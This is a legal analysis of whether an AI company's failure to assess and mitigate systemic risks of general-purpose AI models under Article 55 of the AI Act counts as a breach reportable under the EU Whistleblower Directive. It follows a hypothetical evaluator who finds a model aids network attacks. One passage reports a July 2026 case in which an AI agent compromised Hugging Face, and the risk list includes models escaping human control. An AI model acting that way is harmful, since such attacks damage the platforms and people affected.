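# Whether failing to mitigate systemic risks from general-purpose AI models is a reportable breach of EU law

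## The two laws and the models they concern

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of European Union law they learned about through their work. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, obliges companies that put the most capable AI models on the market to assess and mitigate the large-scale risks of those models. Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has applied to infringements of the AI Act. An employee who reports such an infringement is therefore, in principle, legally protected from dismissal and other reprisals. The extent of this protection depends on what counts as a "breach".

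Suppose an evaluator at an AI company, who tests models for dangerous abilities before release, finds that a new model gives real help with attacks on computer networks. She has written this up, but the release is a week away and nobody has added a safeguard. She wants to know whether the law treats this as reportable, or whether it is only a disagreement with her managers about how much caution is enough, as her employer will probably claim.

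### What the Directive protects

The Directive (the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. Its central rule bans retaliation, meaning any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified detriment to the person who made it. In a guide to the two laws for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, Koivula and Koch give dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and damage to reputation as examples. They add that the employer must prove that any measure against the reporter was unrelated to the report.

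The Directive covers only reports of breaches, meaning acts or omissions that are unlawful or that defeat the object or purpose of the rules. The breach must also concern a field of law listed in Article 2. These fields include public procurement, product safety, environmental protection, public health and data protection, and an annex names the individual EU laws. Artificial intelligence is not a listed field. The evaluator need not wait for the release, however, because reportable information under Article 5(2) includes reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur".

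Article 87 of the AI Act connects the two laws. It provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, and to the protection of the people who report them (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the provision, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The reason, given in Recital 172 of the Act's explanatory preamble, is that whistleblowers on infringements of the Act should have protection under Union law.

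Six later EU laws, including the Digital Markets Act and the regulation on crypto-assets, amended the text of the Directive. The AI Act is not among them in the consolidated version of 30 December 2024, and the Directive does not mention it. The two laws are instead connected by Article 87 of the AI Act. That article uses the word "infringements" where the Directive uses "breaches", and the difference could matter for conduct that obeys the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A directive also takes effect through national statutes, and Koivula and Koch warn that some member states may be slow to bring theirs into line. They cite a 2024 Commission report that found weaknesses in several national versions, including in the range of breaches covered.

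### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, and for the models behind them, such as large language models. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality". The model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and its provider or other developers must be able to build it into a variety of systems.

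Under the practical test in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total for a training run grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. On the reading of the Commission's guidelines in the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller or more efficient variant still counts if the larger model behind it met the test.

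The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules also apply to companies outside the EU that place models on the Union market. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The duties to assess and mitigate risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack apply only to models with systemic risk. If the model from the evaluator's company is outside that class, the company cannot have broken a mitigation duty under Article 55.

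Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that depend on it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

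A chatbot quoting one customer the wrong refund is a fault, but hardly a systemic risk. A model that helps with network attacks, through any product built on it, is much closer to the definition. Because "reasonably foreseeable" effects are enough, nobody needs to have suffered harm yet. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes a July 2026 case in which an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. She presents it as an example of the type of systemic risk the Act was meant to address.

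### How a model comes to be classified

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's figure for general-purpose models. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The Commission says the threshold is under review, and Article 51(3) allows it to change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

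Technology's Legal Edge explains that a provider whose model is above the compute threshold may try to rebut the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether the argument succeeds. A model below the threshold can still count as a systemic-risk model, because the test in Article 51(1) is capability, and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that the model meets it.

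Article 52, as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* page, also requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model meets the condition of high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the two weeks can start before training ends. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate it as such on its own initiative.

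A model above the threshold therefore stays in the class even if the company does not notify it. The company still owes the duties and has probably infringed Article 52 as well. An evaluator who tests a finished model may never see the compute figures, and may have to infer the model's status from whether the company has notified it or from how colleagues in the legal department treat it.

### The dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

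The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Article 113(b) for that date and notes a special rule in Article 111(3) for models already on the market by then. Providers of those models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The evaluator's model is new, so her employer does not get the extra time.

Article 87 has no starting date of its own, so it follows the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. For a year, the duties existed without the matching protection. When the Commission launched a reporting tool at its AI Office in November 2025, it warned that protection under the Directive would not automatically cover AI Act reports until August 2026, and that confidentiality would be the main safeguard in the meantime (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Some reports could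 already qualify for protection if they concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

The Directive seems to cover a report made now about something that happened in, say, March 2026. The Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's phrase "reports concerning infringements of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 onwards", in which the date could refer to either the report or the infringement. Pingen takes it to refer to the report. That seems the better reading, since Article 87 applies the Directive to "the reporting" of infringements and the duties were already binding in March.

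News that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" refers to the main rules for high-risk AI systems, which concern systems in sensitive uses and are separate from the duties on models. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves those rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

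The final text of the Omnibus does not amend Article 55, Article 87 or Article 101, which sets the fines for model providers. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changes only Article 56, on codes of practice, so Articles 51 and 52, on classification and notification, stay the same. It amends Article 113 but does not change the date for model duties. It does not amend the Directive.

### Who enforces the rules

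Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the AI Office. Recital 31 of the Omnibus restates this exclusive competence. National authorities supervise many AI systems, but they cannot fine a provider for breaching its duties on a general-purpose model. Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, a person who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office qualifies for protection on the same terms as one who reports to a national authority.

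The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers also date from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, request corrective measures and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's employees have.

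Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act covers. These measures can include stopping a provider from making a model available on the market. The Commission must first make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. In a case like the evaluator's, a well-documented report a week before release could, at least in theory, supply that evidence. The report would have to show that the company appears to have broken a rule, because evidence of danger alone would not be enough.

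The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also hear the provider before deciding. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

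Article 101 allows a fine only where the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Directive's definition of a breach does not include this condition, so the evaluator does not have to prove that anyone at her company was careless or meant to break the law before reporting.

It is uncertain whether the Commission will use these powers often. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which still depend on the 2027 EU budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, argued that such a small office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. An office of that size will learn little about what happens inside those companies unless people who work there report it.

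### The questions the evaluator has to answer

Koivula and Koch give an example of a protected report in which an employee of a model provider discloses that a systemic-risk model has inadequate cybersecurity protection, in violation of Article 55. The example is useful, but it starts from an established violation, and the evaluator still has to work out whether the shortcoming she has seen is one.

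An employee considering a report can first check that the model is a general-purpose one with systemic risk, and that the AI Act already imposes a duty on the company at this stage of the model's life. If it does, she has to ask whether the company has breached that duty or acted in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. Her protection depends on whether she had reasonable grounds, at the time of reporting, to believe that her information was true and within the scope of the Whistleblower Directive. As Koivula and Koch stress, she can be wrong about the infringement and still be protected. But to judge whether her belief is reasonable, she needs a fair idea of what the rule requires of her employer.

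## Breach in its first sense: an unlawful act or omission

To report a breach in the first sense, under Article 5(1)(i) of the European Union's Directive, the evaluator must identify an act or omission by the company and a rule that made it unlawful. That rule must also belong to the "Union acts and areas" that the Directive covers. This last requirement is harder to meet than it should be because the AI Act is not on the Directive's list of laws.

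### Acts, omissions and unlawfulness

The evaluator is worried that the model has no safeguard against use in network attacks. Nobody at her company has forged a test result or lied to a regulator, but the definition treats omissions the same way as acts. It would be hard to apply to Article 55 otherwise, because that article requires providers to act, for example by evaluating models and mitigating risks. A company usually breaches such a duty by doing nothing or by stopping halfway.

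An omission is unlawful only if the law required the missing step, and no rule requires most of the tests a company leaves undone. There must also be a time by which the company had to act, and a delay is not a breach until that time has passed. The AI Act sets a fixed period for some duties, such as two weeks for notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model. It sets no fixed period for mitigation, so an insider will usually have to measure the delay against an event, most obviously the model's release.

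An act or omission can be unlawful without being criminal. Recital 3 of the EU Whistleblower Directive refers to breaches of Union law whether national law classes them as administrative, criminal or something else. A missing risk assessment is therefore unlawful even though the AI Act punishes it only with an administrative fine. The AI Act is a regulation and binds companies directly, so the evaluator does not have to find a national statute that repeats Article 55.

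Breaching rules made under a covered law also counts. According to recital 19, a reference to a law in the Directive's Annex includes the implementing and delegated measures adopted under it. The same should hold for the AI Act. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold by delegated act, a provider whose model entered the systemic-risk class only because of that change could still commit a breach.

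### Gravity and fault

The definition sets no minimum level of seriousness. Article 11(3) of the Directive indirectly confirms this, because it lets member states allow their authorities to close a case when the breach is "clearly minor", but closing the case does not affect the reporter's protection. An employee who reports that a required document was two weeks late has, in principle, the same protection as one who reports that the document does not exist.

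The directive does not require each report to pass a test of harm, though an employer might cite the recitals to argue that it does. Recital 1 describes whistleblowers as people who report breaches "harmful to the public interest", and recital 5 refers to breaches that can cause serious harm. But recital 5 explains why the legislature chose certain fields of law for protection. Article 11(3) would make little sense if each report had to pass such a test, because it preserves protection for people who report clearly minor breaches. Recital 22 comes closest to an exception, since it lets member states send purely personal grievances, such as a quarrel between two colleagues, to other procedures. An argument about releasing a model may well turn personal, but it is not purely personal because it concerns the model.

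How serious a breach is matters more to the authority than to the reporter. Under Article 11(5), member states may let an authority that receives a large number of reports deal with serious breaches first.

Fault is similarly relevant to the fine but not to whether there was an infringement. The European Commission can fine a company only for intent or negligence, but the wording of Article 101 makes this a separate finding from the infringement. Suppose a software error makes the company's test suite skip its network-attack tests while the dashboard shows a pass. If the company took every reasonable precaution, the Commission may have no basis for a fine. The required evaluation still did not happen, and the engineer who notices the error can report that.

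Some legal duties, however, require only a proper effort, and a company that made that effort has not breached the duty even if the outcome was bad. Carelessness is then part of the breach itself, not just a condition for the fine. Whether the mitigation duty is of this type depends on the wording of Article 55.

Even a careless infringement may never lead to a fine, because Article 101 lets the Commission decide whether to impose one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the AI Office's preferred first tool as the "technical compliance dialogue", in which the office assesses compliance and clarifies questions with the provider. The office expects these dialogues to continue after August 2026 and perhaps to intensify. So a manager who tells the evaluator that "Brussels would never fine us for this" may be right, but the evaluator may still have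 a breach to report.

### Breaches that have not happened yet

A report must contain "information on breaches", which under Article 5(2) of the Directive can consist of reasonable suspicions and can concern a breach that has not yet happened. The breach may be in the reporter's own organisation or in another that she deals with through her job. An outside tester whom the company hires for a month can therefore report on the company as well as on her own employer.

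For future breaches, the test of "very likely to occur" applies to the breach, not to the harm that might follow. A whistleblower who sees only a 2% chance that anyone will use a model for a major attack still has information on a potential breach if the company is nearly certain to release the model without a safeguard that the law requires. If the company has done everything the law requires, no breach is likely, even if she is sure that criminals will misuse the model.

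"Very likely" is a demanding standard, and the Directive attaches no percentage to it. In the evaluator's case, a breach will occur only if the release goes ahead and the safeguard is still missing that day. If she puts the first at 90% and the second at 80%, and treats them as independent, the combined chance is 72%. A court might call that likely but hesitate to call it very likely. A signed release decision, or an email refusing her request for a safeguard, would bring both figures close to certainty, so she has good reason to keep such documents and to ask for a written decision if none exists.

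An employee does not need proof before reporting, because Recital 43 of the European Union's Directive extends protection to people who lack positive evidence but raise "reasonable concerns or suspicions". It excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" and information that is already fully public. The Directive therefore does not protect an employee who only repeats what the company has published about its own testing, but one who knows that the published account leaves out a failed test has something to report.

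She should still be protected if her report leads the company to postpone the release and the breach she predicted never happens. Otherwise the law would protect only people whose warnings were ignored. Protection depends on what she had reasonable grounds to believe when she reported.

Article 5(2) also covers attempts to conceal breaches. If the evaluator's manager asks her to move the worst results into an appendix that the AI Office will not receive, she can report the request whether or not the attempt succeeds. The concealment must relate to an actual or potential breach, so keeping an embarrassing result from journalists does not count if the company has complied with its duties. But giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request is itself a ground for a fine under Article 101.

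### The missing entry in the Annex

All of this assumes that the AI Act is one of the "Union acts" to which a breach can relate. The Annex to the Directive lists laws on seal products, timber and tobacco, but not the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not add it.

The legislature added the Digital Markets Act to the Annex of the Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937). That amendment appears in the Act's full title, alongside one to Directive 2020/1828 on collective lawsuits by consumers. The AI Act's title also includes an amendment to Directive 2020/1828, but none to the Whistleblower Directive.

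An employer's lawyer could build a respectable argument on this. *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2019) describes the Annex as "an exhaustive list" of the areas and laws covered. It is a March 2019 note in which the presidency of the Council, the body where national governments negotiate EU laws, summarised the final compromise on the Directive. Recital 19 makes references in the Annex dynamic, so that they follow a listed law when the legislature amends or replaces it. The AI Act did not replace any law on the list, so the recital does not bring it within the Annex. The lawyer would add that Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive as it stands, including its limits, so whistleblowers relying on Article 87 would not be covered.

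The argument fails at that last step. Article 87, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, is a single sentence that applies the Directive to reports of infringements. If it left the Directive's scope unchanged, it would have no effect. Courts avoid readings that deprive a provision of any effect, and the Court of Justice has often preferred the reading that makes an EU rule work. The natural reading of Article 87 is that the Directive covers the AI Act, whether or not anyone has updated the list.

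The word "exhaustive" in the 2019 note means that courts may not add laws to the list by analogy, but Parliament and the Council could still extend protection through a later law of at least equal rank, as they did in 2024. The Commission's statements about its reporting tool, as Pingen describes them, rest on the same reading. The Commission's view does not bind the Court of Justice, but an employer would need a strong reason to persuade the Court to reject it, and an omission from a list seems a weak one.

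Article 87 is probably enough as a matter of EU law, but its link to national law is weak. The Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private employer, which is why each member state needs a statute. Article 87 is part of a regulation, and regulations bind private parties. But the rules it refers to are mostly instructions to member states, for instance to prohibit retaliation, and it is unclear whether the reference alone turns them into duties for a company. If a national statute has its own list of covered laws that also omits the AI Act, the evaluator would have to ask a court to interpret the statute in line with EU law. National courts must do this as far as they can, but they need not rewrite a statute that plainly says the opposite.

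### Other routes into the Directive

Despite that gap, the same facts might still qualify under Article 2(1)(c), the broadest alternative, which covers "breaches relating to the internal market" and has no list attached. The AI Act looks like an internal-market law, since one of its aims, according to recital 1 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, is to improve how that market functions. Recital 16 of the Directive adds that measures of this kind help remove distortions of competition. A provider that skips months of expensive testing can undercut a rival that pays for it, which is a distortion by any ordinary standard.

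This argument would make many of the Annex's entries unnecessary. Many of the laws listed there, including those on crypto-assets and digital markets, are also internal-market laws, and the legislature would not have needed to list them if Article 2(1)(c) already covered every breach of such a law. The examples in Article 2(1)(c) are also narrower, namely competition rules, State aid and corporate tax. The Council of the European Union's 2019 note also supports a narrower reading, since the compromise text attached to it already contained the recital on the internal market, and its drafters still called the Annex exhaustive. The internal-market route is worth pleading in the alternative, but the evaluator should not rely on it alone.

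The Annex entries on product safety provide a firmer basis but cover less. They include the general product safety rules and the EU's harmonised rules for manufactured products. These rules still apply because Article 2(9) of the AI Act, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, provides that the Act is without prejudice to other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the guide for the Future of Life Institute, argues in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that whistleblowing rules on product safety may already cover some AI concerns.

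Only some failures to mitigate systemic risks would qualify, because the employee would have to report a breach of product-safety law, and Article 55 is not part of that law. A talking toy that gives a child dangerous instructions is a good candidate. A model that companies use over the internet, and that helps a skilled attacker find weak points in a power company's network, is a poor candidate because it is not obviously a consumer product and the people at risk are not its users.

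The entry on network security is less relevant to the evaluator's problem than it sounds. It refers to the 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems, which a newer directive has replaced. According to recital 14, that law requires operators of essential services, and some digital companies such as cloud providers, to secure their systems and report incidents. These duties concern an organisation's own network, whereas the evaluator is worried that the model will help people attack other people's networks.

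The entry fits better with Koivula and Koch's example of a systemic-risk model with inadequate cybersecurity. If the provider also runs a cloud service within the scope of the network-security rules, weak protection of the servers that hold the model could breach both those rules and Article 55. An employee who reports it could then come under the Directive without relying on Article 87. Where the facts allow, a report that mentions both laws is safer than one that mentions only the AI Act.

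### Unlawful is not the same as dangerous

The Directive's first recital refers to people who learn of "threats or harm to the public interest" at work, while its operative articles protect those who report breaches. Harmful conduct is usually also unlawful, since legislatures tend to prohibit what they consider harmful. But when a technology develops faster than the rules for it, conduct can threaten the public interest without being unlawful.

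EU law protects workers who warn of a danger at work, even if they don't identify a breach of law. Recital 21 of the Directive recalls the 1989 directive on health and safety at work, under which workers must not suffer for asking their employer to reduce a hazard and may go to the authorities if they consider the employer's measures inadequate. A warehouse worker who complains about an unstable shelf does not have to cite a regulation on shelving. But the 1989 directive covers only safety at work, so it gives the evaluator no similar right to complain about what a model may do to people outside the workplace.

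In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose main complaint was this gap. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to promise, among other things, not to retaliate against employees who raised such risks. The complaint is now partly out of date in Europe, because the AI Act entered into force that August and its Article 55 makes at least some failures to deal with those risks infringements. The complaint still holds for models outside the systemic-risk class and for dangers that remain after a provider has done all the law requires.

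Some legislatures have gone further and made danger itself reportable. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose work concerns the most serious safety incidents, which would probably include an evaluator. It protects them when they report a violation of the law, or when they report activities by their company that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground requires no violation, but the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, broadly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. French law is wider still, because its general definition of a whistleblower, in a 2016 anti-corruption law revised in 2022, includes a person who reports in good faith a threat or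 harm to the general interest. Article 2(2) of the Directive allows member states to extend protection in this way, so an evaluator employed in Paris may be protected for reporting a danger that involves no breach, even if the same report would not be protected in another member state.

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the AI Office's reporting tool as open to reports of "harmful practices or suspected infringements" that could affect health, safety or public trust. That is wider than the Directive's definition of a breach, so the tool can give a misleading impression of what the Directive covers. Someone who reports a harmful but lawful practice may have no protection under the Directive if her employer finds out, even if the AI Office welcomes the report.

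### Two memos about the same model

Suppose the evaluator has a colleague who was due to test whether the model could help with biological weapons, but the schedule slipped and the tests never took place. Both write to the compliance department. The evaluator writes, "This model is dangerous and we should not release it." Her colleague writes, "The biological evaluation required by Article 55 has not taken place, and the release is on Tuesday."

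Her memo is more alarming but, as it stands, the weaker report, because it gives a conclusion about harm without mentioning anything the company failed to do. The memo could be entirely true and the company still within the law, for example if it had assessed the danger properly and taken the measures that Article 55 requires.

His memo identifies an omission and a rule, although he does not know whether the model is dangerous. If someone runs the tests in November and finds no danger, the company will still have released the model without an evaluation the law required. But his claim that the evaluation was "required" must be correct, or at least reasonable. A company that skips an evaluation set out only in its internal plan does not necessarily infringe EU law, but it does if the evaluation was also necessary to meet a legal duty.

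The evaluator can fix her memo without changing her opinion. Article 5(3) of the Directive defines a report as the communication of information on breaches, so she does not have to use a special formula or even cite the right article. But she must add the missing fact. She could write that her tests of 3 October showed that the model gave real help with network attacks, that she sent the results to the release team the next day, and that the team has neither added a safeguard nor recorded why none is necessary. Koivula and Koch similarly advise concentrating on facts rather than opinions and being specific about the rule in question.

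Danger then serves in the report as evidence of a breach. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, so test results that reveal such a risk help show that the company had a risk to mitigate. The lack of any response suggests that it did not do so.

The company's best reply would be that it did respond to her results. Perhaps the release team read them, discussed them for an hour and decided that the risk was acceptable. The facts would then no longer be in dispute, and whether there was a breach would depend on how much the mitigation duty requires of a provider that knowingly accepts a risk.

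## The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks

A company that reads an evaluator's results, discusses them for an hour and releases the model unchanged has probably assessed the risk. Article 55(1) of the AI Act also requires the company to mitigate the risk, but does not state how much mitigation is enough. Three of the duties in Article 55(1) matter to the evaluator: evaluating the model under point (a), assessing and mitigating systemic risks under point (b), and protecting the model against theft and attack under point (d). Point (c), on incident reports, mostly matters after something has gone wrong.

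### Evaluation and adversarial testing

Point (a) of the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards.

An employee without legal training can check whether anyone ran adversarial tests, whether a record of them exists and, fairly easily, when they took place. If testers spent two weeks attacking the model but wrote nothing down, the company has failed to document the testing, however good it was. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, the Act should require the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so a plan to start them after launch is hard to defend.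 The recital allows either internal or independent external testing, so a company does not breach point (a) merely by using its own staff.

Whether the tests were good enough is a matter of judgement. The Act refers to standardised protocols, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that no harmonised standard for general-purpose AI exists yet. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The state of the art also changes, so a test that separated strong models from weak ones in 2024 may no longer do so because every new model gets nearly full marks.

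In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what the AI Office may expect. Several of them work there, although they write in a personal capacity, and the paper grew out of workshops the office convened. They suggest that a useful evaluation reflects the conditions a real attacker would face, can detect changes in the model's performance, relates to the specific risk in question and follows the methods of measurement science.

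Three tests measure whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws, which makes the task much easier than a real attack. A model that fails is therefore probably not dangerous in this respect, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts and covers more of the attack, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could ask for HonestCyberEval first, because it is cheap, and for a harder test only if the model does well.

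Suppose the evaluator's company ran only the cheap test, found that the model solved nearly everything, and filed the result without running a harder test, even though the result showed that one was needed. The company would literally have evaluated the model, but it would plausibly have breached point (a). The breach is not certain, because Mougan and colleagues describe how a regulator might calibrate its demands, and their method does not bind providers.

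### Assessing and mitigating "possible systemic risks"

Point (b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". These risks may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

The word "possible" means that a provider cannot wait for proof of a risk before assessing it. If the company never ran the biological tests, it cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous.

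Some risks are clearly systemic, while others are harder to classify. The Commission's list, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), covers attacks on computer systems, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, models that escape human control, manipulation that harms people, and threats to fundamental rights. The list clearly includes help with network attacks. An employee who worries that a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it would find it harder to show that the risk is systemic. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes considerable uncertainty about the definition of systemic risk, including whether a risk must meet all its elements at once. Carey (2025) goes further in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act has turned systemic risk into "a flexible yet uncertain legal category".

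The uncertainty may even affect which models are classified as having systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that Article 51(1) requires a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. An employer might use this argument against an insider, although a model that helps attackers break into networks would probably meet both conditions.

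"At Union level" refers to where the effects may occur. A provider in California that has studied only the risk to American power grids has not done what point (b) requires. In practice, the risks to American and European grids may differ little, since a model that can find weaknesses in one country's networks can usually find them in another's.

A provider must also assess the sources of the risk, which are whatever produces it in the model or its surroundings. If the training data contained a large collection of working attack code, an assessment that only checks the model's answers to 200 sample questions may miss what the model has learned. How far back a company has to trace a risk is a matter of judgement, but an insider can at least see whether the company tried to trace it.

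The duty covers risks from "use", so it extends to what customers and criminals do with the model. A company does not fulfil it just by forbidding hacking in the terms of service. The reference to "development" suggests that the duty begins before release, which raises separate problems for models that the company never puts on the market.

The duty also continues after release. Under recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for example by adopting risk-management policies and monitoring the model once it is on the market. A risk file that has not been updated since launch is therefore a warning sign, at least if the model is still in use a year later.

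How the company releases the model affects when it has to act. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and keep a copy, and the company cannot recall them. The European Commission concluded in its early answers on general-purpose models that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before such a release, because this may be harder afterwards. A company that offers the model only through its own servers can add a filter later or switch the model off.

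Mitigating a risk means making it less likely or less severe. An employee can easily check whether the company did anything after finding the risk. Whether it did enough depends on how well the measure works and how much the law requires.

### Adequate cybersecurity

Point (d) requires a provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the servers on which it runs. It is mainly about people who steal the model or tamper with it, while the evaluator is worried about what users can do with the model. The two concerns are related because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

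According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, this protection should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and the "circumvention of safety measures". A filter that users can easily bypass may therefore raise a question under point (d) as well as point (b). The recital suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with security policies and both digital and physical access controls.

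Some of these controls are simple to check, such as whether the company has a list of people who can copy the weights and whether a former employee's password still works. But whether controls are "adequate" is a matter of degree, and under the recital they should be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Locked doors and two-factor login might be adequate for a modest model but not for one that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

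The provider must ensure an adequate level of protection, so a theft of the model's weights does not by itself prove a breach of this duty, since a thief may defeat even excellent security. But if the company had known for three months that an unprotected server held a copy of the weights, an employee could report the breach before anyone stole them.

### An obligation of result or of conduct

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which are duties to bring about an outcome, from obligations of conduct, which are duties to make a proper effort. A courier who promises delivery by Friday is in breach if the parcel arrives on Saturday, however carefully he drove. A surgeon who operates with proper skill is not in breach even if the patient dies. If the mitigation duty is an obligation of result, the evaluator only has to show that too much risk remains at release. If it is an obligation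 of conduct, she has to show that the company's response fell short of a proper effort, which is harder for someone who was not present when the company decided on that response.

The argument for an obligation of result begins with the wording. Providers must "mitigate" systemic risks, without a qualifier such as "reasonable" or "as far as possible". The legislature did include qualifiers elsewhere, such as "adequate" in point (d). Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 EU law on online platforms, also requires the largest platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. A lawyer could infer that model providers have a stricter duty than platforms and must actually reduce the risk, so a sensible effort that fails is not enough.

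The description of the wording is correct, but the inference from it is weak. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the negotiators who added one later kept it short. Haste may explain the missing adjectives better than a decision to be strict. The contrast with the Digital Services Act is also smaller than it looks, because "effective" also refers to results.

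The more serious problem is that point (b) does not define the result that an obligation of result would require. If any reduction were enough, a provider could comply by lowering the risk by 1%. Requiring elimination would go beyond the ordinary meaning of "mitigate", and hardly any of the most capable models could then lawfully be on the market. A court would have to choose a level in between. If it asked whether the reduction was adequate or proportionate, it would be judging the provider's measures much as it would under an obligation of conduct.

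Another argument that the mitigation duty is an obligation of result relies on Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine a provider only for intent or negligence. This condition would be pointless if a careful provider could never infringe the Act. But Article 101 also covers duties such as notifying the Commission within two weeks, which a careful provider can breach through an honest mistake. The condition therefore has a purpose even if a provider breaches the mitigation duty only when it is careless.

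Recital 114 is the natural starting point for the opposite view. It describes the obligations on these providers as "aimed at identifying and mitigating" the risks. Its examples, such as adopting policies, monitoring the model and taking "appropriate measures" throughout its life, are all things a company does rather than outcomes.

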